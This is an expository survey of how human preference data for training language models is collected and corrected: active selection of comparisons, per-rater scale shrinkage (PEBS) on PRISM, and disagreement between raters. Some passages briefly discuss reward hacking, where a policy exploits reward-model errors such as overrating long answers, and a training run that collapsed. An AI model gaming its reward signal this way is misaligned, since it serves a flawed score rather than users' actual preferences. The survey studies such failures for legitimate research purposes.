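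The tenfold saving can't come from improvements to the policy during collection, because the policy stayed fixed. The fixed policy also limits exploration, since the learner can't discover a response that never appears among the 100 candidates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* and update the language model along with the reward model. In tests on summaries with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, their version of Thompson sampling reached a given win rate with fewer choices than random selection or two other exploration methods.

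### Exploring while the policy improves

In the largest of these experiments, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters. This team, also at Google DeepMind, used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the raters. The team compared four training methods:

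| Method | Who writes the responses for rating | How the learner picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | At random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 choices | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 choices | The most informative of 16 responses |

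In the last method, the reward model has 100 extra output networks, or heads. Each head adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one, which helps keep the heads different. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses, every head predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first response. The learner then asks for a rating of the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across heads.

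This rule distinguishes estimation uncertainty from rater disagreement, at least in principle. If half of the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a rating will help show which half is right. If all the heads predict that raters will split 50-50, the variance is zero, so the learner doesn't choose that pair for rating. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

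With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed training matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Exploration explains only part of this gain, because the online method, which picks pairs at random, also did much better than offline training. Online updating included fresh responses from the current policy, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16, and an "affirmative nudge", a small constant that makes each update lean towards the sampled responses. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed even with a steady supply of new ratings, unless the team stopped early or slowed the learning, which lowered quality somewhat.

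The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration. The two methods also use different types of head, but the larger heads did not improve the other methods, so the extra gain probably comes from the choice of pairs. The information-directed method chooses pairs essentially by infomax, which performed worse than Thompson sampling in the earlier study. Infomax often selects poor responses for rating, which may do less harm when the policy is improving and produces fewer of them.

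Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million choices matching a billion offline. This figure is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. A billion offline choices is 5,000 times as many as the team used, and the formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. The tenfold gain is a measured result, but it has the usual weakness of gold-model experiments, since the simulator that supplied the training choices also judged the final policy.

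### When random pairs are good enough

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found little or no benefit from active selection. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which uses new responses from the policy instead of a fixed data set. Their active method favours prompts where the policy's responses vary most, then takes the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It did not reliably beat choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

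This method doesn't measure uncertainty about what raters think. A request for a poem has many possible answers whether or not the learner knows people's taste in poems, and a large gap in implied reward can mean that the policy is already confident. Thompson sampling also beat a similar method in Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence about selection by disagreement between heads. It does show that random pairs from the current policy are a strong alternative to active selection, because they are already varied and take almost no computation to choose.

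Active selection did help in runs that were prone to collapse. When a small Gemma model trained on harmlessness with one of the AI judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and hardly changed with active selection. The drop with random pairs varied widely because some runs collapsed and others did not.

Oh and colleagues also show that new ratings can't fix errors in the judge that provides them. When the judge was weak, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting policy while losing over ten points on the benchmarks. If a reward model overrates long answers only because it has seen few of them, an online learner will write long answers, raters will reject some, and the score for long answers will fall. But if the raters themselves are biased, every new round of ratings reinforces the bias.

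### Old responses, new responses and different raters

In the 2026 DeepMind study, each prompt appeared only once, so every rating went to new responses. This suits a reward model, because a rating of a new item usually improves it more than a repeat rating does. The previous DeepMind study, by Dwaracherla and colleagues, suggests what a repeat would add. Their simulator gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, as would happen if every pair of responses split people roughly 75 to 25. A second rating would therefore contradict the first more than a third of the time, which matters most when a developer has to judge one particular response.

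Repeated ratings are worth more when the list of candidates is fixed. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and tried to recover the order of their true values. Their best method chooses new pairs after each round, like a chess tournament. It favours pairs whose predicted result is close to even, using the score p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model overtook it only after more than 17,500. The method takes longer to run because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. The score p(1 − p) is also highest for pairs already known to be evenly matched, so the method can use up ratings on pairs where people really disagree. Choosing pairs by the variance between heads would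 avoid this.

In the first example, the next rating should go to the better response, even though its average is lower, because that response's estimate is less certain. If all approval rates were equally likely beforehand, its estimate is 0.40, and one more rating would move it to 0.50 or 0.33. The ordinary response already has 100 ratings, so one more would move its estimate by less than 0.01. If the policy has improved since it wrote these two responses, rating a new one might be more useful still.

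The developer may also be able to choose who rates. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select the comparison and the rater together. Each rater has a reliability s, as in Liu, Lu and Sun's model of raters who differ in accuracy, but here s can also vary by subject. For a given comparison, the information in a rater's choice is proportional to

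s² × p(1 − p)

where p is that rater's chance of picking the first response. If the two rewards are equal, a rater with an s of 2 provides four times as much information as one with an s of 1. If they are two points apart, the less reliable rater provides more, 0.105 against 0.071. The reliable rater almost always picks the better response, so the choice reveals little about the size of the gap. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a developer shouldn't always ask the most expert person.

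They tested the method on PRISM, a data set that records who gave each rating, and grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics. With 5,000 choices selected in batches of 50, the reward model picked responses that people had scored 69.7 on average, compared with 68.7 for random selection. Choosing only the raters gave 69.3, and choosing only the comparisons gave 68.4, worse than random selection. In batches of 100, the full method beat random selection by only half a point.

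Choosing raters by reliability can leave minority views underrepresented. This model also assumes one true reward, so people whose taste often differs from the majority's will seem unreliable. On close comparisons, a rater with half the reliability provides a quarter of the information, so the learner will seldom ask such people. Their views then stay thinly sampled for the same reason that a response with low ratings by chance does.

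### Optimism in collection and pessimism in release

Exploration and caution conflict only if the same rule chooses both what people rate and what the developer releases. Showing a poor response to a rater uses up one rating, and that rating helps correct the mistake, whereas releasing a policy that gives poor responses affects everyone who uses it. It therefore makes sense to be optimistic when choosing what to rate and pessimistic when choosing what to release. Suppose an optimistic rule collects more ratings for the better response in the first example, which goes from one approval in three to 40 in 50. Its lower bound rises from 0.06 to 0.67, while the ordinary response, with 60 approvals in 100, has a lower bound of 0.50, so the cautious rule now picks the better response.

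Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm. At each step it chooses the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound of any response. It then shows raters the response with the highest upper bound beside a random one. The final policy answers each prompt with the response that had the highest lower bound at any point during collection. They prove that the loss on even the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. Offline pessimism has a similar rate but depends on being given data with good coverage, which this algorithm collects itself.

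The proof assumes that the intervals are valid and that the learner can show any response. For language models, Mehta and colleagues have to change the method, since a random string of words would lose every comparison and teach the learner nothing. They build the new version on DPO and estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. Both the pessimistic and optimistic halves of the strategy depend on such an estimate. If all the heads share an error, the estimate doesn't reflect it, as in any ensemble, so the pessimistic half doesn't penalize it and the optimistic half doesn't seek out responses that would reveal it. Raters may still see responses affected by the error if the policy starts to produce them often, so it is a good idea to include some ordinary responses from the current policy among those they rate.

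The cost to raters depends on who they are. Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish paid annotators, for whom only the number of labels matters, from people using a live service, for whom the quality of every response matters. They measure the loss to a live user as the best possible reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown. If the best response is worth 2 points and the user sees responses worth 1.5 and −1, the loss is 1.75. For someone who wants a poem, that is a small nuisance, but for someone who asks about a drug dose it could be serious. (Paid annotators aren't indifferent to what they read either, if exploration leads to abusive or disturbing text.)

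A developer can limit this loss by exploring in only a small share of conversations. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a small fraction of optimistic customers is enough to prevent most of the failures, even if the others are pessimists. In their bound, the loss from exploring is inversely proportional to that fraction, so with a tenth as many optimists, the total loss may be ten times as large. The developer can also avoid exploring on sensitive subjects, but responses on those subjects will then still have few ratings.

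*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) does not use pessimism. Its algorithm selects the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty for people to compare, then returns a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The idea is that pessimism is unnecessary once data collection has made the uncertainty small everywhere.

Liu, Shi and Sun tested both the plain and the pessimistic policy in a simulation with five features. As they collected more choices through active selection, the estimated reward weights became more accurate. The plain policy's loss nevertheless stayed constant, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell, roughly in proportion to 1/√T after about 700 choices. This may be because the learner could ask only about comparisons from a fixed pool, while the released policy could choose actions outside it. In the PRISM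 test, however, Liu, Shi and Sun picked the response with the highest predicted reward, without a penalty for uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues likewise used their 100 heads only to choose pairs and trained the policy on a single plain estimate, so their tenfold saving is evidence only for the optimistic half of the strategy.

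## Data that identify each rater: shrinking individual rating scales

Even when a developer chooses carefully who rates what, the same score can mean different things from different people. An 80 out of 100 is high praise from a strict rater and a mild complaint from someone who usually gives 95. A developer who knows which person gave each rating can correct for these habits, but needs enough ratings from each person to learn them. This is a second kind of sparsity, since a data set with a million ratings can still have only six from any one rater.

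### Generous raters and raters who use the whole scale

Suppose three people rate the same two responses. The first gives them 90 and 70, the second 60 and 40, and the third 95 and 15. The first two raters both score the responses 20 points apart, but the first has a higher offset, meaning they give higher scores overall. The third has a steeper slope, because they score the same responses 80 points apart.

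Educational testing has a long tradition of correcting for offsets. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to ratings of hate speech. For two neighbouring marks on a scale,

log(chance of the higher mark / chance of the lower mark) = c − d − s − t

where c is how hateful the comment is, d is the difficulty of the question, s is the rater's severity and t is the threshold between the two marks. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 comments with 11,143 human annotators, and compared the people with nine language models. The models' ratings put the comments in much the same order as people's did (a correlation of 0.92), but the models set a higher bar for calling a comment dehumanising or violent. So raters can agree on the order and still use the scale differently.

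A rater's scale need not be linear. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers where a 0.2 from the first is equivalent to a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first is equivalent to a 0.9 from the second. They also cite John Langford, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores for a machine-learning conference in 2012 and found that it generally did significant harm. Wang and Shah's explanation is that each reviewer may give too few scores to estimate that reviewer's habits.

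### How PEBS fits and shrinks the lines

Shrinkage is an obvious remedy for that problem, and Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to reward models. (The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage.) The method starts with one reward model, trained on everyone's comparisons. For each rater, it then fits the straight line that best predicts that person's ratings from the reward model's scores:

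rating = offset + slope × reward score + noise

Finally, it moves each offset and slope toward the population's, using the general shrinkage weight V/(V + S). Here V is the variance of true offsets (or slopes) between raters, and S is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate. For a slope,

S = noise variance / (number of ratings × variance of the reward scores)

where the reward scores are those of the responses that this person rated. Someone who has seen only responses of similar quality reveals little about their slope. For an offset, measured at the rater's average reward score, S is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings. To estimate V, Raj takes the variance of all the fitted slopes and subtracts the average S, because part of the spread between fitted lines is only noise.

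Raj's main test uses PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. On these data, V is 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes. The offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points and the noise has one of 23.5, so the noise in a single rating is about twice as large as the usual difference in generosity.

With these figures, consider two raters, Ana and Ben. The average rater gives 60 to an average response and ten points more for each extra point of reward. Ana's and Ben's ratings both suggest an offset of 80 and a slope of 20, but Ana has rated six responses and Ben has rated 100. If the variance of the reward scores is one for both of them, the results are:

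| | Weight on own offset | Offset | Weight on own slope | Slope | Prediction for a response one point above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common line | 0 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Ana, 6 ratings | 0.56 | 71.1 | 0.22 | 12.2 | 83 |
| Ben, 100 ratings | 0.95 | 79.1 | 0.83 | 18.3 | 97 |
| Own line, no shrinkage | 1 | 80 | 1 | 20 | 100 |

Shrinkage leaves Ben's line nearly unchanged. Ana's line keeps about half of her unusual generosity but little of her unusual slope, because slopes vary less between people than generosity does and six ratings give a poor estimate of hers. If the reward scores of the six responses she rated were half as spread out, the weight on her own slope would fall to 0.07.

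### Results on PRISM

PRISM is a hard test because its conversations include opinions on controversial subjects as well as ordinary requests. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated the responses on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. They rated 68,371 responses, about 46 each. Kirk and colleagues warn that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

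Raj used ratings from the 1,394 participants with at least six usable ratings, and a reward model built on a Qwen language model with 7 billion parameters. Raj repeatedly set aside a fifth of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest. The error is the root mean square difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line | 25.52 |
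| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Giving each rater their own line reduced the error by 7.02% compared with the common line, and shrinking those lines increased the reduction to 8.58%. Shrinkage improved on the unshrunk line for 77.3% of raters, but the average gain was small because most people in PRISM have given enough ratings to fit an adequate line without it.

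The benefit is clearer when Raj limits the number of ratings per person. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while shrinkage beat it with five or more. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line. Correct weights shouldn't make predictions worse on average, so the estimated weights were probably wrong for such small samples. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

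Nearly all of PEBS's improvement on PRISM comes from the offsets, which reflect how generous each rater is. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Shrinking the offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information about the responses.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when the test set aside whole conversations, so that other ratings from the same conversation couldn't help. On that stricter test, another method, P-GenRM, achieved 8.13% by sorting people into learned types, but it needs more computation for each prediction.

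### Other data and other reward models

PEBS also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 items. With so many ratings per person, this is weak evidence about sparse feedback. Raj repeated the tests on PRISM and PluriHarms with three different reward models, including one from the Llama family, and the error fell in all six combinations. On conversations from the OpenAssistant project, grouped by author, the gain was only 1.21%. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, it was 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 17.96%. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which suit a 100-point slider better than five categories.

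In another set of tests, the method sometimes made predictions much worse. The tests used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as if each were a rater. The table shows the reduction in error when predicting coherence scores, for reward models trained on either coherence or verbosity.

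| Language model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small (22B) | 20% | 42% |
| Yi-1.5 (34B) | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | −171% | 43% |

A figure of −171% means the error almost tripled. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, also did about 60% worse after training on coherence. After training on verbosity, by contrast, coherence predictions improved, but verbosity predictions got worse on all four models in the table. Raj found that the Yi and Llama models trained on coherence gave almost the same score to every response, but doesn't claim that this caused the failures.

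Five criteria are a poor substitute for a population of raters because five lines give a much less reliable estimate of V. In Raj's simulations, having to estimate V increased the squared error of the slopes by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and about 4% with 100. The failures are a good reason to check PEBS on new data before using it, but they don't show that it fails for human raters whenever the reward model comes from the Llama family.

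### Why best-of-n still picks the same response

If a rater's line slopes upward, a response with a higher reward score always gets a higher predicted rating. For three responses with reward scores of −1, 0 and 1, Ana's shrunk line predicts ratings of about 59, 71 and 83, and Ben's predicts 61, 79 and 97. Both lines put the responses in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same response with or without PEBS. Raj proves this for any list of responses, and the measured accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with the common line and with the shrunk ones. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a shrunk line that sloped downward, and only slightly.

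Combining raters doesn't change the order either. If every rater's line rises, the average and lowest predicted ratings both rise with the reward score. If the reward model overrates long answers, they stay at the top under all these rules. A lower confidence bound can move an uncertain response down the list, but PEBS measures uncertainty about raters, not responses, so it can't protect best-of-n from reward hacking.

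The result applies to corrections that a developer makes after training the reward model. Correcting the ratings themselves can change the order, because different people may have rated different responses. If Ana gives one response 75 and a rater who is 20 points stricter than she is gives another 65, the second response should probably rank higher.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found changes of this kind in ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries for OpenAI. By raw average, the best AI summaries came from the model T5. Correcting for each rater's severity and use of the scale moved two models trained with human feedback above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The highest-ranked model had received many of its ratings from unusually severe raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of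 concept. They had to fit their rater model separately for each summary-writing system, which makes comparisons between systems less reliable, and many summaries had only one rater.

### Where the size of a score matters

Some training methods use the size of the gap between two scores as well as their order. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy weights each response by e^(r/τ). If a rater's line replaces the reward r, the offset shifts every score equally and cancels, but the slope remains, and doubling it has the same effect as halving τ. When τ is 20, one extra point of reward makes a response 1.8 times as likely, relative to the others, under Ana's slope of 12.2, and 2.5 times as likely under Ben's slope of 18.3.

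Most of PEBS's gain on PRISM comes from offsets and is therefore irrelevant to this kind of training. Raj does report a 5.7% improvement in the average negative log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. That is puzzling, since an offset also cancels when one person compares two responses. Unusual slopes seem a more likely cause.

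Raj also ran a small reinforcement learning test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a reward model from the Skywork series. Once the policy reached a KL distance of about 1, performance collapsed with the uncorrected reward but held up with PEBS. The difference in the judge's score was 2.16, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Raj describes the test in one sentence, without identifying the judge, giving the number of runs or explaining how the individual lines became a reward for one policy. If PEBS simply made the rewards smaller, a stronger KL penalty might have prevented the collapse just as well. The result justifies a larger test that includes a stronger KL penalty for comparison, but it is weak evidence that correcting for individual raters reduces reward hacking.

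Raj also relabelled preference pairs using the corrected scores and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on comparisons from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But if the correction applies the same increasing linear function to both scores in a pair, the corrected and uncorrected scores give the pair the same label. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's. Relabelling with uncorrected scores would test this.

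### When there are fewer labels per item

Older annotator models usually estimate how reliable people are, not how generous. They compare each person's labels with other people's labels for the same items, then give more weight to those who tend to agree with the rest. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, simulated this with six labels per item and with two. The estimated reliabilities varied widely between people with six labels, but shrank toward the prior with two, so everyone seemed about equally reliable and the model behaved more like a majority vote. Braylan and colleagues consider this desirable because weighting people confidently but wrongly can be worse than weighting them equally.

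Shrinkage didn't entirely prevent that problem. Across 288 simulated data sets, Braylan and colleagues found that weighting people by reliability gave little or no benefit on most tasks when there were fewer than five labels per item. For yes-or-no questions with that few labels and a wide range of annotator ability, weighted voting was right 85.8% of the time and unweighted voting 86.3%. With five or more labels per item, weighted voting was right 94.3% of the time and unweighted voting 92.2%, and the correlation between estimated and true reliability rose from 0.58 to 0.89. Weighting often helped even with few labels when the task was to mark the positions of body parts in pictures.

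The estimates for each person also depend on how many labels that person gave. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, compared five dentists, who rated about 4,000 X-rays, with nearly 200 online workers, who each rated some of about 3,000 pairs of sentences. Estimates for the online workers were much noisier, partly because each had given far fewer ratings and partly because more of them were careless.

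PEBS doesn't require several people to rate the same response, because it compares each person's ratings with the reward model's scores. This suits PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. But PEBS relies on the reward model's scores being right. If someone receives excellent responses that the reward model underrates, PEBS will wrongly treat that person as a generous rater.

With only one rating per person, nobody can estimate individual lines, but the scores still contain some information. Wang and Shah consider two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Always choosing the item with the higher score can't guarantee a better result than a coin toss, because the reviewers' scales may be completely different. A random choice that favours the higher score more strongly as the gap between the scores grows is always better than a coin toss, if sometimes only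 slightly, as long as each reviewer gives better items higher scores. Under one version of this rule, a gap of 0.25 gives the higher-scored item a 60% chance of being chosen.

### What happens to an unusual rater with six ratings

Shrinkage is most accurate on average, but it makes an unusual person who has given few ratings look more typical than they are. The table gives the typical error in the estimated offset of someone with six ratings, calculated from PRISM's variances and expressed in points on the 100-point scale.

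| True offset | Common line | Own ratings only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 11 points from average | 10.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 22 points from average | 21.5 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| 32 points from average | 32.3 | 9.6 | 15.3 |

The most unusual raters would do better if their scales were estimated from their own ratings alone. If offsets are normally distributed, this applies to about one in ten raters who have six ratings each. But a developer who doesn't use PEBS will probably use a common scale for everyone, and compared with that, shrinkage helps unusual raters most. The raters it makes worse off are close to average, because the common scale already suited them.

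Compared with the common line, PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and made them worse for 28.1%. Most of the 28.1% may well be ordinary raters whose few ratings made them look unusual, although Raj describes them as rare, extreme raters harmed by shrinkage. Raj's recommendation to check how the method affects minorities is still a good one. To find the people whom shrinkage itself harms, a developer should compare PEBS with each rater's own unshrunk line, which predicted better than PEBS for about 23% of raters.

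Shrinking each person's estimated scale toward those of others of the same age or background, instead of toward the whole population's, wouldn't help much. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could explain the differences between individual lines. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Two people from the same group can use the slider very differently, so a developer needs ratings from each of them. This finding is about how people use the scale, and it doesn't show that demographic groups have the same opinions about the content of the responses.

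A straight line can represent an opposite taste only by sloping downward, and shrinkage makes a downward slope unlikely when ratings are few. Suppose someone's ratings fall by ten points for each extra point of reward, while the average person's rise by ten. After 100 ratings, the shrunk slope is −6.5, and PEBS predicts that this person will prefer the responses that others dislike. After six ratings, the slope is +5.6, so PEBS predicts that the same person will share the majority's preferences, but less strongly. For people whose tastes differ in more complicated ways, even many ratings wouldn't help, because one line can only keep or reverse the reward model's order. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a more flexible reward model that learns several features of responses and adapts to how each person values them. It clearly outperformed the alternatives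 when the training data contained enough disagreement, and otherwise did about as well.

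## Data with several raters per item: noise or minority view

PRISM shows how differently people use a rating scale, but it can't show whether two people disagree about the same response, because no two participants rated the same one. Data sets with several ratings per item can show this, but the reason for a disagreement is harder to determine. When three people prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other, the fourth may have different tastes or may not have read the responses properly.

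### What raters disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two public data sets. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

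The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and listed the causes of disagreement. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have several.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
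| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from personal preferences, not mistakes. In one case, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites their study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements.

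The study doesn't establish that taste caused most of the disagreements, only that it could have. The last row of the table covers errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or forgiven. The list has no entry for raters who clicked at random, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a careless vote will usually look like a difference in taste.

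The evidence is better when raters give reasons. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts. On 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of cases where two raters gave one of these posts different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same as for two raters who chose the same label. So most of these raters seem to have relied on the same words but set different thresholds for "hateful", although Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate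 stable differences from noise.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from real variation by having raters check each other's reasons. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and then judged whether each explanation made sense. A label given for an invalid reason counts as an error, while different labels with valid reasons count as real variation. This took 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements for only 500 items, so it is practical for auditing a sample but not for labelling a whole training set. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to develop a test of whether a labelling task has one shared answer, in which case averaging is reasonable, or consistent differences between people. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found, on the same kind of task, that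 disagreement persists as more ratings come in and that noise alone can't explain it.

Comparing groups of raters is less informative than it seems, because groups with the same preferences can choose opposite winners by chance. For MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. If 82% of crowdworkers and 82% of experts favored the same response in every pair, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 9% of such cases by chance.

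### Asking the same person again

Suppose 75% of votes favour response A over B. Perhaps a quarter of people always prefer B, or perhaps everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake a quarter of the time. In both cases, two different people agree 62.5% of the time. But if each person answers twice, their two answers always match in the first case and match only 62.5% of the time in the second.

In one such check, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Different people agree with each other about as often: about 63% of the time in Anthropic's study and 73% in OpenAI's. If people go against their own usual preference 20%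 of the time, they will repeat a choice 68% of the time, and two people with identical tastes will agree just as often. The test was small and concerned an unusual task, the use of remembered personal information. Still, instability on this scale could account for much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in larger data sets. In PRISM they identified 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, but 29% of the ratings of equivalent prompts still differed by more than 15 points.

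The team also examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the text was identical. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion and 32% to people forming one on the spot. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement and describe only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such ratings are overall.

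Removing inconsistent raters can favor one view over another. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The difference in scores may partly reflect the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who removes inconsistent raters may therefore also remove more tolerant people. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

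Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many of three responses as they liked, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two raters. A method that keeps only the winner would discard the other accepted responses. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are reasonable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

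Chua and colleagues connect the result with Malaysia's cultural diversity, but the 79% alone is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural views. The study does show that a response can lose a comparison even though most people find it acceptable.

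### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't reliably give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide people. One model, which they trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, gave an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 on divided pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters considered tied. So even when raters disagreed, the model usually scored one response clearly higher.

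The team also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify strongly divided pairs. They measured how often a method ranked a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair without such a split, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's vote instead of only the majority's.

Models that predict a spread of scores did better. One version predicts the mean and variance of raters' scores for each response. It counts a gap of less than half a point between the two responses' scores as a tie, a gap of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at detecting pairs that divided raters, and was about as accurate as ordinary models at predicting which response raters preferred. A model that predicts how many raters will give each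 mark from one to five scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Perfect detection would score 1.0, so these models would still miss many divided pairs.

Muhumuza and colleagues saw a related problem with majority labels, which make a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. A classifier trained on these labels was right on 80% of the posts that raters agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. Part of that drop is inevitable because the test treats the majority label as correct, so on a two-to-one split even one of the three original raters, picked at random, would be right only 67% of the time. About 30% of the classifier's predictions on disputed posts matched a minority rater.

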